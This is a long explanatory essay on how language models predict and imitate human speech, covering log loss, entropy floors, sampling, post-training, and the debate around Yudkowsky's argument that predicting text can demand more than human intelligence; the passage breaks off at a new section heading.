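# Predicting and imitating human speech: what abilities it takes, and how well language models do it

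## What it means to predict, imitate or model a speaker

Language models are computer programs that learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and can then produce new text. Everyday chatbots are language models with some further training. Because language models learn from human writing, they raise the question of whether a machine that talks like a person needs as much intelligence as a person, or less, or more.

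There is some support for each answer. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA played a psychotherapist using simple text-substitution rules. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) recount in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that people had very personal conversations with it and even asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed. ELIZA had almost no intelligence, so it can take very little intelligence to produce talk that people respond to as if it came from a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, argues for "more" in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), because a writer can write anything, while the predictor has to work out what that writer will write. (GPT is OpenAI's family of language models.) Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he wrote the post to counter the middle answer, the idea that a machine which learns to imitate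 human text has no reason to become smarter than the text.

These answers are partly about different tasks, so it helps to distinguish them before comparing their difficulty. ELIZA only had to keep a conversation going, while Yudkowsky's predictor has to give a high probability to the exact words of one writer.

### Learning to predict text

A language model takes in and predicts text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses several models to study written English, including OLMo 2 1B, which has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. In a large collection of web pages, its tokens average just under five characters each. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "So long and thanks for",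 and an imaginary model with a vocabulary of four words gives 0.44 to *all*, 0.33 to *the*, 0.15 to *your* and 0.08 to *that*.

Training repeats this step an enormous number of times on text where the next token is already known. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to raise the probabilities of the tokens that came next. The error on a single token, called surprisal, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the phrase continues with *all*, the surprisal is −log₂ 0.44, or about 1.2 bits; if it continues with *that*, the surprisal is about 3.6 bits. The average surprisal over a whole text is the log loss, and a lower log loss means better predictions.

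This measure is oddly strict. If the author wrote *the* and the model put most of its probability on *your*, the loss is high, no matter how good the sentence with *your* would have been.

### A speaker with three answers

Suppose that someone puts the same question to a speaker on many occasions. The speaker answers *yes* with probability 0.7, *no* with probability 0.2 and *maybe* with probability 0.1, and nothing shows in advance which answer is coming. A predictor that has these probabilities exactly right will have an average log loss of

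−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits.

This number is the entropy of the speaker's answers, and no predictor without further information can beat it on average. A predictor that knows only the three possible answers, and gives each a probability of one third, has a log loss of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The general rule, with *p* for the speaker's true probabilities and *q* for the predictor's, is

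log loss = H(*p*) + D(*p*‖*q*).

H(*p*) is the entropy. D(*p*‖*q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) over the possible answers. It is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so it measures the loss added by the predictor's errors. For the uniform guesser, it is a little over 0.4 bits. Better training can reduce the divergence but does not change the entropy.

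Perplexity expresses the same loss as an effective number of equally likely choices. It equals 2 to the power of the loss in bits. The uniform guesser has a perplexity of 3, and the well-informed predictor has one of about 2.2. Because perplexity is calculated per token, it fairly compares only models that split text into the same tokens, so Scheibner and colleagues measure per character instead.

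Log loss penalises false confidence heavily. A predictor that gives 0.98 to *yes* and 0.01 to each of the others correctly ranks *yes* first, since the speaker says it seven times in ten. But its average log loss is about 2.0 bits, worse than the uniform guesser's, because its loss is more than six bits each time the speaker says *no* or *maybe*.

### The entropy floor

Real text, too, has an entropy floor, which is the log loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor with the same information. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, attribute this floor to entropy intrinsic to language, which limits how accurate any language model can become.

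The condition "with the same information" matters because the floor depends on both the text and what the predictor has to go on, so extra context can lower it. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, the words "Yesterday, the weather" are almost certainly followed by *was*, but the next word could be *nice* or *bad*, and nothing in the text settles which. (Someone who was outdoors yesterday could easily tell.) In the second, some friends meet in a bar and order a drink. A predictor that no longer has access to the word "bar", several words back, must allow for the possibility that they order a three-course meal.

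If seventy of a hundred people always answer *yes*, twenty always *no* and ten always *maybe*, a predictor that has only these proportions has a loss of 1.16 bits per person, the same as for a single speaker who wavers between the answers in those proportions. A list of who answers what would reduce the loss for the group to zero, but no such list exists for the single speaker. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes a similar theoretical distinction between uncertainty that more context could remove (a fact to look up, a user's known preferences) and a subjective remainder, as in creative writing, that no added information would settle. In Majumdar's equations, these two parts make up the whole gap between a model and perfect reliability. That holds only if the full context, including the subjective part, completely determines the output, which would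 not be true of a speaker who really did choose at random.

Nobody knows the true entropy of human writing as a whole, which is the lowest log loss a model could reach. Claude Shannon tried to estimate it in the middle of the last century by having people guess a text letter by letter. A model's measured loss is an upper bound on the entropy, as Scheibner and colleagues explain, but it doesn't show how much lower the entropy might be. A falling log loss therefore shows that a model is getting better at prediction, but not how much more it could improve. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates the entropy for its calculations by fitting a value to measured losses, and also tries four assumed values to see how much depends on the choice.

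### From predicting to talking

A model that predicts text can also generate it through sampling. The program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, has the model compute new probabilities for the longer text, and draws again. In the textbook illustration, after the program adds *all* to "So long and thanks for", the model gives *the* a probability of 0.77, and the process continues to the end of the passage.

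Developers usually adjust the model's probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin write that always choosing the most likely token produces generic, repetitive text, while plain sampling produces too many strange words, because the unlikely tokens are so numerous that together they come up fairly often. A common compromise is to divide the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 favours the likely tokens even more, which makes the text more predictable but less like the speaker's. With the three answers, a temperature of 0.5 amounts to squaring each probability and rescaling, so that 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

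Talking also differs from prediction in the text the model continues from. During this training, the model always continues from what the human author wrote, even where its own guess was different, but when it generates text, it continues from its own output. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post, presenting an argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, gave the example of chess commentary. The model writes that the queen has been captured when it is still on the board, and then has to continue a kind of text that no chess book contains. Another commenter replied that human writers also make such mistakes, then notice and fix them, and that a program could do the same. Whichever commenter is right about a given model, low log loss on human text does not by itself guarantee that the model can imitate human writing well over a long passage.

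### Three standards of success

The table compares four machines applied to the wavering speaker. The last column gives the chance that the machine's answer matches the speaker's on a given occasion.

| Machine | Probabilities of *yes*, *no*, *maybe* | Log loss (bits) | Same answer as the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the true probabilities | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.16 | 54% |
| Samples at temperature 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 1.42 | 65% |
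| Guesses uniformly | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 | 33% |
| Always answers *yes* | 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 70% |

The first machine imitates the speaker perfectly, so no test on the answers alone could tell the two apart, however long the record. Yet it agrees with the speaker only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), because the two draw their answers independently. A machine that always answers *yes* agrees 70% of the time, more than any other machine, but a hundred of its answers in a row would be enough to tell it from the speaker. The best imitator here is not the best guesser, so how well a machine does depends on which standard is used.

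Three standards are in use for judging whether a machine predicts or imitates speakers. A machine **passes for a person** when judges cannot tell its output from a person's, the standard in Alan Turing's imitation game. It **matches a population** when its answers have the same distribution as the answers of a group of people. It **predicts a particular person** when it gives high probability to what that person actually says or does.

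The example of the hundred people with fixed answers shows that a machine can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. A machine that answers *maybe* to everything passes for a person, since ten of the hundred do the same, but it represents the group very badly. A machine that draws an answer for each person from the overall proportions will match the population closely but be wrong about some forty-six individuals. A list of names and answers predicts every individual perfectly but would not pass for a person.

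Predicting individuals well does not always mean predicting the group well, either. Suppose that all hundred people are waverers, each with the same probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The best single guess for each of them is *yes*, which will be right about seventy times in a hundred, but together the guesses describe a unanimous population. A predictor that reports its probabilities, instead of only the most likely answer, avoids this error.

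### Base models and post-training

A model with only the training described so far is called a base model, and all it does is continue text. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) illustrates this with a message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. An assistant would offer advice, but a base model continues the text, and given only that message, the most likely continuation may be more of the same person's complaint. According to *Story Imprinting* (2026), base models have no assistant character of their own, so the researchers who wanted one to respond in character first had to put examples in the prompt.

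Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a problem solver. Jurafsky and Martin list three stages. The model first learns from examples of instructions and good responses. Then it learns from pairs of responses in which people, or another model, have marked the better one. Finally, it practices on problems whose answers a program can check and is rewarded for getting them right. None of these stages trains the model to match what people in general would have written. Raters may well prefer a reply to the overwhelmed worker that few people would give, so post-training can make a model more useful while making its output less representative of human speech.

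How much of the base model's repertoire survives post-training is open to dispute. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model's initial training teaches it to simulate many different characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is confident that this is an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it fully explains their behavior, because post-training might also give a model goals beyond producing plausible text.

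### A mental model of a speaker

A mental model of a speaker is an internal representation of what the speaker knows, wants and is likely to say, and having one helps to predict the speaker. People form such models of one another all the time, and cognitive scientists have described the process as a kind of calculation. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), an observer considers possible combinations of a person's goals and beliefs, works out how someone with each combination would act, and gives more credence to the combinations that fit what the person actually did.

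Speaking and writing are actions. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas describes a writer as someone whose beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate, which leads to a text. A predictor can reason backwards from the opening of a document to narrow down what its author could believe and want. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as values and style, that persist across everything one speaker writes. The same person may be formal at work and casual with friends, so predicting their behaviour requires both the persona and the situation.

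A mental model in this sense can be very simple. Three numbers are enough for the wavering speaker, as long as the question stays the same. If the question changes, those numbers are useless, but a predictor that represented why the speaker wavers might still have some basis for a prediction.

A mental model of a speaker does not have to work the way the speaker's own mind does. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people doing sums are not thinking about either. Similarly, knowing that a system was trained to predict does not tell us how it works inside. Yudkowsky expects it to work differently from human thought, because its task is different. A commenter under the post conceded that one can predict things without simulating them, but argued that the more a prediction has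 to reveal about its subject, the closer the predictor must come to containing a simulation. Log loss cannot show how a predictor works inside, because any two programs that give the same probabilities get the same score.

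## The argument that predicting people is harder than being one

Many people conclude, when they first learn how language models are trained, that a model cannot become smarter than the people who wrote its training text. One commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* had heard this from skilled Google engineers, who reasoned that even a huge network must level off at a human level because the internet is at that level. In a March 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever agreed that it looks that way on the surface, but disputed the claim.

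The view is plausible. If an author gets a sum wrong, a model that predicts the right answer has a higher loss on that token than a model that predicts the mistake. Training therefore seems to favour a model exactly as good as the author and penalise a better one. Yudkowsky replied the following month that a model needs more ability than the author to predict what the author will write, including the mistakes.

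### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky argues mostly through examples, but the reasoning behind them comes to something like this:

1. In training, a model's loss on a token depends only on the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next.
2. What came next often depended on more than the writer's thinking at that moment. It could depend on a calculation the writer had already done, on how an experiment turned out, or on habits of mind that the writer is unaware of.
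3. So lowering the loss sometimes takes an ability that the writer did not need.
4. A predictor with only the writer's abilities would still have avoidable loss, and training would still favour changes that reduce it.
5. The training task therefore does not top out at human intelligence.

Yudkowsky also concludes that GPTs are unlikely to think the way humans do, because their task is different and harder. This follows only if different tasks lead to different ways of thinking, and the examples support that premise much less than they support the claim that the task is harder.

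### Products followed by their primes

Suppose a list on the internet has entries that each give the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Writing the list is easy, because the writer can pick two primes, multiply them and put the product first. But a predictor reading from left to right sees only the product at first, so it must factor the product to give a high probability to the digits of the first prime.

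Log loss puts a figure on the difference. Take primes of 1,024 bits, which are a little over 300 digits long. About one number in 710 is prime at that size, so a predictor that cannot factor, and treats all such primes as equally likely, has a loss on the first prime of

log₂(2¹⁰²³ / 710) ≈ 1,013 bits.

A predictor that can factor has a loss of one bit if the two primes come in random order, and of zero if the smaller always comes first. Once the first prime is known, either predictor can get the second by division. (The 1,013 bits assume a predictor that makes no use of the product until it has the whole first prime. Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 how to compute the rest of such a prime quickly from the product and the leading half of its digits. A predictor that knew the method, and saw each digit after guessing it, would lose only about half as much.)

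If the primes come first, the difficulty disappears. The predictor still loses about 1,013 bits on each prime, because nothing shows which ones the writer picked, but no amount of ability would help with that, and the product then takes only a multiplication. More generally, suppose a writer picks *x* at random and computes *y* from it by some easy rule. The total entropy is the same in both orders:

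H(*x*) + H(*y*|*x*) = H(*y*) + H(*x*|*y*).

Here H(*y*|*x*) is the entropy of *y* for a predictor that already has *x*, and it is zero because *x* determines *y*. If no two values of *x* give the same *y*, then H(*x*|*y*) is also zero, and an ideal predictor does equally well in either order. A predictor with limited computing power does worse when *y* comes first, because computing *y* from *x* may be quick while recovering *x* from *y* takes impractically long. Since *y* contains all the information needed to determine *x*, nearly all of the 1,013 bits belong to the divergence, the part of the loss that a better predictor could remove.

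Factoring was a safe example of a hard problem in 2023, but the example needs checking now because AI systems have become good at mathematics and at finding attacks on encryption, and the widely used encryption method RSA relies on factoring being hard. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports two factoring records in September 2026, the second by an Anthropic researcher using the company's AI and idle graphics chips. Ordinary, non-quantum computers still cannot factor 2,048-bit products of two 1,024-bit primes. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit products, but keys of 2,048 bits and above are still secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

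Rumours of a much faster factoring method circulated that same month. By 29 November, America 2.0, which tracks them in *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), had found no published algorithm that greatly improves on the number field sieve, the best method known. This autumn's AI-made breakthroughs on logic puzzles and on the distribution of primes do not supply one either. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* that the cryptography paper Anthropic published on 30 November also left RSA intact.

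Nobody has published a practical way to factor the product of two well-chosen 1,024-bit primes, but we can't rule out that someone has an unpublished one. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later, a British official confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

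Yudkowsky's imaginary list now has at least one real entry. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives a 270-digit product followed by its two 135-digit prime factors. By the calculation above, a predictor that cannot factor would lose about 439 bits on the first prime. Weis had to factor the product, using Claude, whereas whoever made the challenge number only had to multiply the primes. A model trained on enough copies of the page could memorize the digits and avoid the loss without factoring.

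### Hashes, and what counts as imitation

The argument also works with other procedures that are easy to run forwards and hard to reverse. A hash function, for example, quickly turns any text into a short string of characters. For a good hash function, no published method of recovering the text is much better than trying texts until one fits. Yudkowsky imagines pairs on the internet, each made up of a hash followed by the text it came from. If the writer chose the text from a million equally likely phrases, a predictor that cannot recover it has a loss of about 20 bits, while one that could test all million phrases would have none.

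Yudkowsky uses these pairs to contrast language models with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to produce examples while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Even if the discriminator could compute hashes, the first network could fool it by making up a phrase, hashing it, and putting the hash in front. It could do this without being able to predict what any actual writer had written.

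Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments to this use of GANs, arguing that a GAN's task would be even harder than a language model's if it had to complete someone else's text so that the result looked human. In the hash example, when the hash comes from someone else, the only convincing completion is the right phrase, so an imitator has to do the same work as a predictor. Producing a pair is easy when the imitator is free to choose both halves. A language model that generates text by sampling lacks that freedom, because it draws the characters of the hash before there is a phrase for them to match.

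Christiano also thought, though he wasn't sure, that people who talk about "imitation" in machine learning usually mean models like GPT. If so, the contrast in Yudkowsky's title is partly one of terminology. The argument depends on the difference between making up a plausible text from scratch and predicting the rest of a text someone else began.

### Text with the world behind it

Text rarely contains a hash followed by the input that produced it, but Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story what happened on a particular day. The writer only had to find this out, but a predictor given the methods section, or the news up to the day before, has to forecast it. Perhaps no human is clever enough to do that well.

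Nobody knows how much of a model's loss is avoidable when it predicts the results of elections or experiments. A product determines its prime factors, but the text before an election result may not determine the result, and then some of the loss is entropy that no model could remove. However, a slightly better grasp of chemistry gives slightly better predictions of how an experiment came out, while a partial idea of how to reverse a hash doesn't improve predictions at all. Election and experiment results are therefore probably better examples of what training could teach than factoring or reversing hashes.

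Yudkowsky credits Sutskever with the compact version of this point, that a model learning to predict text is learning about "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". In the interview with Patel, Sutskever began with a different idea, that one could ask a good enough network what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he suggested, the network might extrapolate from people who do. Patel asked where the insight would come from, if not from data about ordinary people. Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it.

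These are separate claims, and the argument about loss supports only the one about understanding. No real text records what the imaginary sage wrote, so training never checks the extrapolation. (Whether models have in fact outdone the people they learned from is a question for experiments.)

Seven months before Yudkowsky's post, the pseudonymous writer Janus similarly argued in *Simulators* (2022) that something able to predict everything would be more formidable than anyone it had learned from. On this view, the limit on what a body of text can teach is the structure of the world that all the texts together imply, not the ability of the most capable author. For example, a thousand sailors' logs might together contain enough information to work out the shape of a coast that none of the sailors had seen in full. Janus allowed that extracting this structure from the text might not be easy.

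Yudkowsky's last line, "GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors", sounds like a rejection of this. One commenter saw no real conflict, because Janus uses "simulation" for what happens when a program samples repeatedly from a predictive model, much as one might run a model of physics forward step by step. A later critic of *Simulators* objected to the word, because a simulator ordinarily works out how a system develops through time. The critic granted that a perfect simulation of the Earth would predict all its text, but argued that nothing close to that happens inside GPT-4. Zack M. Davis replied that the critic had missed the point, but agreed that language models are predictors and probably do not work by stepping a simulation forward. *Simulators* therefore supports Yudkowsky's view of what the training objective rewards, but leaves open how a model meets that objective.

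### Mistakes, revisions and a nonsense word

Yudkowsky uses the wrong sum, which was the best case for a human ceiling, to argue against that ceiling. An outsider has to know you very well to predict which errors you will make, even though making them takes no skill. An actress playing you would reproduce your errors, but that wouldn't mean she was as error-prone as you are.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who wrote the longest critique in the comments, divided errors into systematic and random ones. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to emulate the process that caused it. For example, if a pupil never carries when adding, one can predict that the pupil will get 75 for 47 + 38 by adding without carrying. This takes no more arithmetic than the pupil knows, although someone first has to work out that the pupil adds this way. Kulveit compared predicting random errors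 to predicting lottery numbers.

Yudkowsky's next point is that people spend hours or days on much of what they publish, while a model predicts each token in one pass through its layers, a fixed series of computing steps that Yudkowsky loosely put at 200 for GPT-4. A person can take an hour to write a rap battle that the model has to predict as it goes, though Kulveit and others pointed out that some people can also improvise rap. The model does get a new pass for every token, with everything written so far available to it. But a writer who thought of the punchline first, and then wrote the opening lines to lead up to it, has an advantage that extra passes over those lines would not fully make up for. A tight limit on computing steps makes the task harder and also makes the model less likely to succeed at it.

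Yudkowsky's "simplest" case is a person who is asked for random words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker has ever posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. If "mongo" is a single token, the mind's loss on it is 2.3 bits, compared with 15.6 bits for a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Such a mind could imitate the speaker very well, but that ability wouldn't mean it was only as smart as the speaker. Yudkowsky was not claiming that GPTs had reached this level.

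Kulveit found the "mongo" example misleading because a mind that could make such a prediction is far beyond anything we can picture. Even a very clever mind with limited power would not spend much effort on a string introduced as random. And if nothing in the speaker's past writing bears on the choice of "mongo", no predictor, however intelligent, could keep giving 20% to the right word over many such trials. The primes are a much cleaner example because the text certainly contains the answer.

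Yudkowsky also uses "mongo" to argue about how a predictor would work. He thinks identifying the speaker in the necessary detail is harder than saying "mongo", so he rejects the picture of a machine with a difficult general ability to be any human, plus a simple part that decides which human to be. Similarly, someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip is not mostly behaving like flint. Christiano agreed that GPT probably does not work by first settling on a person and then simulating that person. But people, unlike flint, have thoughts to copy and write many of them down, and Christiano's main question was what a model does with those written thoughts.

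### Whether "being a human" is a task

The fiercest dispute was over Yudkowsky's statement that it is "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs are being trained on a harder task than being an actual human. Kulveit agreed that predicting internet text can demand more than human intelligence, but thought the comparison was plainly wrong. Kulveit argued that part of what human brains do is reduce their errors in predicting what the senses will deliver next, and that this task has no upper limit either. For example, a friend of Kulveit's had analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the paper on the detection of the Higgs boson, which required a human brain to model the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions. Perfectly predicting either text or one's own senses would require understanding everything that can be understood in the observable universe.

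Yudkowsky agreed that the claim was false if it compared the two tasks at perfect performance, but replied that the post had meant something narrower: "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task."

Kulveit still thought the comparison was mostly a type error, because predicting text is a task that can be done well or badly, while being a human already implies some level of skill. One can fix this by specifying a skill level for each, but then neither is harder than the other. A person can function as a human but can't predict text as well as GPT-4, while GPT-4 could predict text at that level but couldn't function as a human. Similarly, a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number that its owner can't memorize, but this shows very little about which is more intelligent. Kulveit did call GPT-4 superhuman in breadth, because it models the writing of all humanity, but suspected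 that humanity could do better if every person were assigned one other person to study in depth.

Other commenters defended the post by restating it. One paraphrased it as saying that the text-prediction objective keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches the human level. Kulveit accepted that claim but still rejected the sentence about being human as a step in the argument for it. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* suspected a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticized. The reviewer added that more intelligent humans are better at the things humans try to do, so "being a human" has no cap at the human level either.

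The critics are right about the sentence, but the argument against a ceiling does not need it, since none of the five steps involves how hard it is to be human. One defender noted that human performance can be exceeded at practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. This makes Yudkowsky's conclusion easier to defend, but also less specific to language models.

### The best possible loss and the loss a model reaches

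A task can be very hard to do perfectly without any model coming close to doing so. Christiano imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in some sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But winning a third of the time is not impressive, because a program can do that while ignoring the encrypted message. Such a program's loss in predicting the opponent's move is 1.58 bits, where zero is possible. Christiano thought reaching GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier than doing as well as a human at the human task.

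Kulveit made the same point with lotteries. A perfect lottery predictor would need godlike powers, but we can't learn much from that about the people who want to predict the winning numbers. Brains and language models both have limited computation, and it is more useful to ask how they divide it up.

The cryptographic examples refute the ceiling most clearly, but they may be the least likely to shape a real model. If a product followed by one of its 1,024-bit prime factors appeared once in every billion tokens, learning to factor would lower the average loss by about a millionth of a bit per token. A very slight improvement at placing commas would lower it more. Training also changes a model in small steps, and a model with half a factoring algorithm predicts primes no better than a model with none. One commenter expected models to memorise whatever was particularly hard and otherwise to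 concentrate on the "sea of easier sequences".

Another commenter saw no reason to think that existing designs could predict that well at any realistic size and with any realistic amount of text, and wanted Yudkowsky to make it plausible. A defender answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting the claim that GPTs could *never* become superintelligent because they merely imitate, and was not forecasting near-perfect prediction. That reply is fair, but it implies that the post gives little reason to expect superhuman models soon.

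Averaging over tokens can also hide a model's ability. The commenter Ward A gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People test whether a model can name the country, but in training, predicting "rainy" and "capital" counts just as much. Ward A believed that GPT-2, an early model, was already better than humans at predicting almost all text except the small part that people care about, such as answers to maths tests. If so, tests designed around human concerns underrate these models. Word-guessing contests have since compared humans and language models directly.

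A commenter called titotal used chess as an example, imagining a future GPT trained on every game between humans but none played by computers. titotal argued that this model would focus on predicting what Magnus Carlsen would play, which takes a brilliant understanding of chess, but that the chess program Stockfish would still easily beat it because Stockfish is designed to be good at chess. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the training data named the winner before listing the moves, one could type "This is a game which white wins:" and get superhuman play. titotal was not persuaded and called this pattern matching on human games.

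Shlomi's example uses the same reversal as the primes, but it probably overstates how well the predictor would play. By Bayes' rule, learning that White wins multiplies the probability of every complete game that White wins by 1/P(White wins), which is 2.5 if White wins 40% of human games. A game too brilliant for any human to have played remains almost as improbable as before, so a perfect predictor that wrote both sides' moves would produce the ordinary range of human victories. But to give the right odds at each move, the predictor has to know how much every move improves White's chances, perhaps better than any player does. So, as with the actress, titotal may be right about how the predictor would play, and Yudkowsky about the ability it would need.

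### Thinking in order to predict, or by way of predicting

Christiano agreed with much of Yudkowsky's conclusion: GPT is a predictor, its thinking is likely to be very unlike ours, and it would become far more intelligent than any person if its predictions kept improving without limit. But the loss function doesn't determine how a model's most useful thinking relates to its predictions. The model might think *in order to* work out what a person would say, or it might do its useful thinking *through* the prediction, by reproducing the steps a person would go through.

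Suppose we want a model to forecast how a news story will turn out. We could have it predict the outcome directly, or have it predict the words of a person thinking the question through step by step and use that person's conclusion. If the second forecast is better, then some of the model's ability comes from having learned to copy useful steps of human reasoning, which lead it to correct conclusions for the same reasons they lead people there. Christiano thought each method was more capable in some ways. Direct prediction draws on tacit knowledge about news stories that humans lack, while copying human steps seemed to him the best way to use models for most economically valuable work.

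The training objective doesn't limit a model to the human level, but the ceiling view may still be partly right, because a model that does its best thinking by reproducing human steps may depend heavily on how good those steps are. A model that predicted people almost perfectly would gain nothing from copying their steps except a little extra computation. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before models could predict that well, so how much they depend on copying is an empirical question.

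It also weakens Yudkowsky's second conclusion. If copying written reasoning is an easy way to lower the loss, then training on text will push a model towards some human ways of thinking, at least where people have written their reasoning down. Kulveit expected differences in data, design and computing limits to produce human-like thinking in some places and very unhuman methods in others. The later reviewer observed that an argument about *different* thinking depends mainly on whether the training task is different, not on whether it is harder.

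### What is proved and what is not

The list of products and primes disproves the claim that an imitation objective can never reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the text. The objective does have a limit, because no predictor's average loss can be lower than the entropy of the text, but the writers' intelligence does not determine that limit.

Even if predicting people is harder than being one, a real model may not rise above the human level by predicting text. Sutskever disputed in 2023 that prediction limits models to the human level, but he still held in November 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people" (quoted in Patel 2025, *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). The two views are consistent, because a task can reward an ability that the learner is bad at acquiring. AI systems have since produced mathematics that no human had,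 but their developers also rewarded them for correct answers, so their success does not show what prediction alone can do. The reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* had already called the question of what a model trained purely on human text could do "academic in 2024", because developers were adding so many other kinds of training.

The argument also does not prove that a good predictor must have an alien mind, though Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected it to have one. Log loss does not show how a predictor works inside, so finding out how closely a model copies human reasoning would require evidence about what it represents while it predicts.

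## What a predictor must infer about the speaker, and what models are found to represent

A text seldom states its author's beliefs and purposes, but they affect what the author writes next. A good predictor therefore has to infer something about the author from the words so far. Researchers can use probability theory to work out how much an ideal predictor could gain from such inferences, but they have to examine the internals of language models to find out whether the models make them.

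### A sum over possible speakers

Suppose a predictor knows which speakers could have written a text and how each of them writes. The ideal probability of the next word is then

P(*next* | *text*) = Σ P(*s* | *text*) × P(*next* | *text*, *s*),

where the sum runs over every possible speaker *s*. The first factor is the probability that *s* wrote the text so far, and the second is the probability that *s* would go on with that word. Bayes' rule gives the first factor: multiply how common each speaker is by how probable the text would be coming from that speaker, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

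Say there are only two speakers, Ann and Bob, and each is equally likely to have written the text. Ann spells "colour" with a *u* with probability 0.9, and Bob does so with probability 0.1. Later in the text, the writer needs a phrase for fourteen days. Ann writes "fortnight" with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.2; otherwise they write "two weeks". Before reading anything, the predictor should give "fortnight" a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Once it has read "colour", the probability that Ann is writing goes up to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and "fortnight" gets

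0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

For Ann alone, or for Bob alone, the spelling of "colour" and the use of "fortnight" are independent. Seeing "colour" helps to predict "fortnight" only because it is evidence about who is writing.

A predictor that ignores the first word has an average log loss of 1 bit on the second. Using the first word lowers this to 0.83 bits, and being told the writer's name would lower it to 0.72. A predictor that has only the text can't remove that last 0.1 bits or so, which is therefore part of its entropy floor. If "fortnight" appears, the probability that Ann is writing rises to 0.97, and from then on not knowing the writer's name adds very little to the predictor's loss.

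A predictor can produce the probabilities the formula gives without containing separate models of Ann and Bob or adding anything up. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, defines the least it must keep. A summary of the text is sufficient if the ideal next-token probabilities depend on the text only through that summary. Here the number 0.9 would be enough, and the predictor could discard the word "colour". It could also treat all speakers who would continue in the same way as one speaker. Hong notes that this definition covers only the next token, and that a summary sufficient for several tokens ahead has to meet a stricter condition.

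The *s* in the formula can stand for anything hidden that shapes a whole document. Kong and colleagues study a mathematical model of text in which all documents share some rules of language, but each also has its own context. A predictor can learn the shared rules from the whole collection, but must infer each document's context from that document alone. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) assumes that hidden concepts generate the text and examines whether next-token training can recover them. According to its theorem, under certain conditions the model's internal representations approximate the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. Those probabilities would be very similar to the first factor in the sum. But nobody knows whether real text comes from such a process, so the theorem only suggests what to look for inside a model.

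### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

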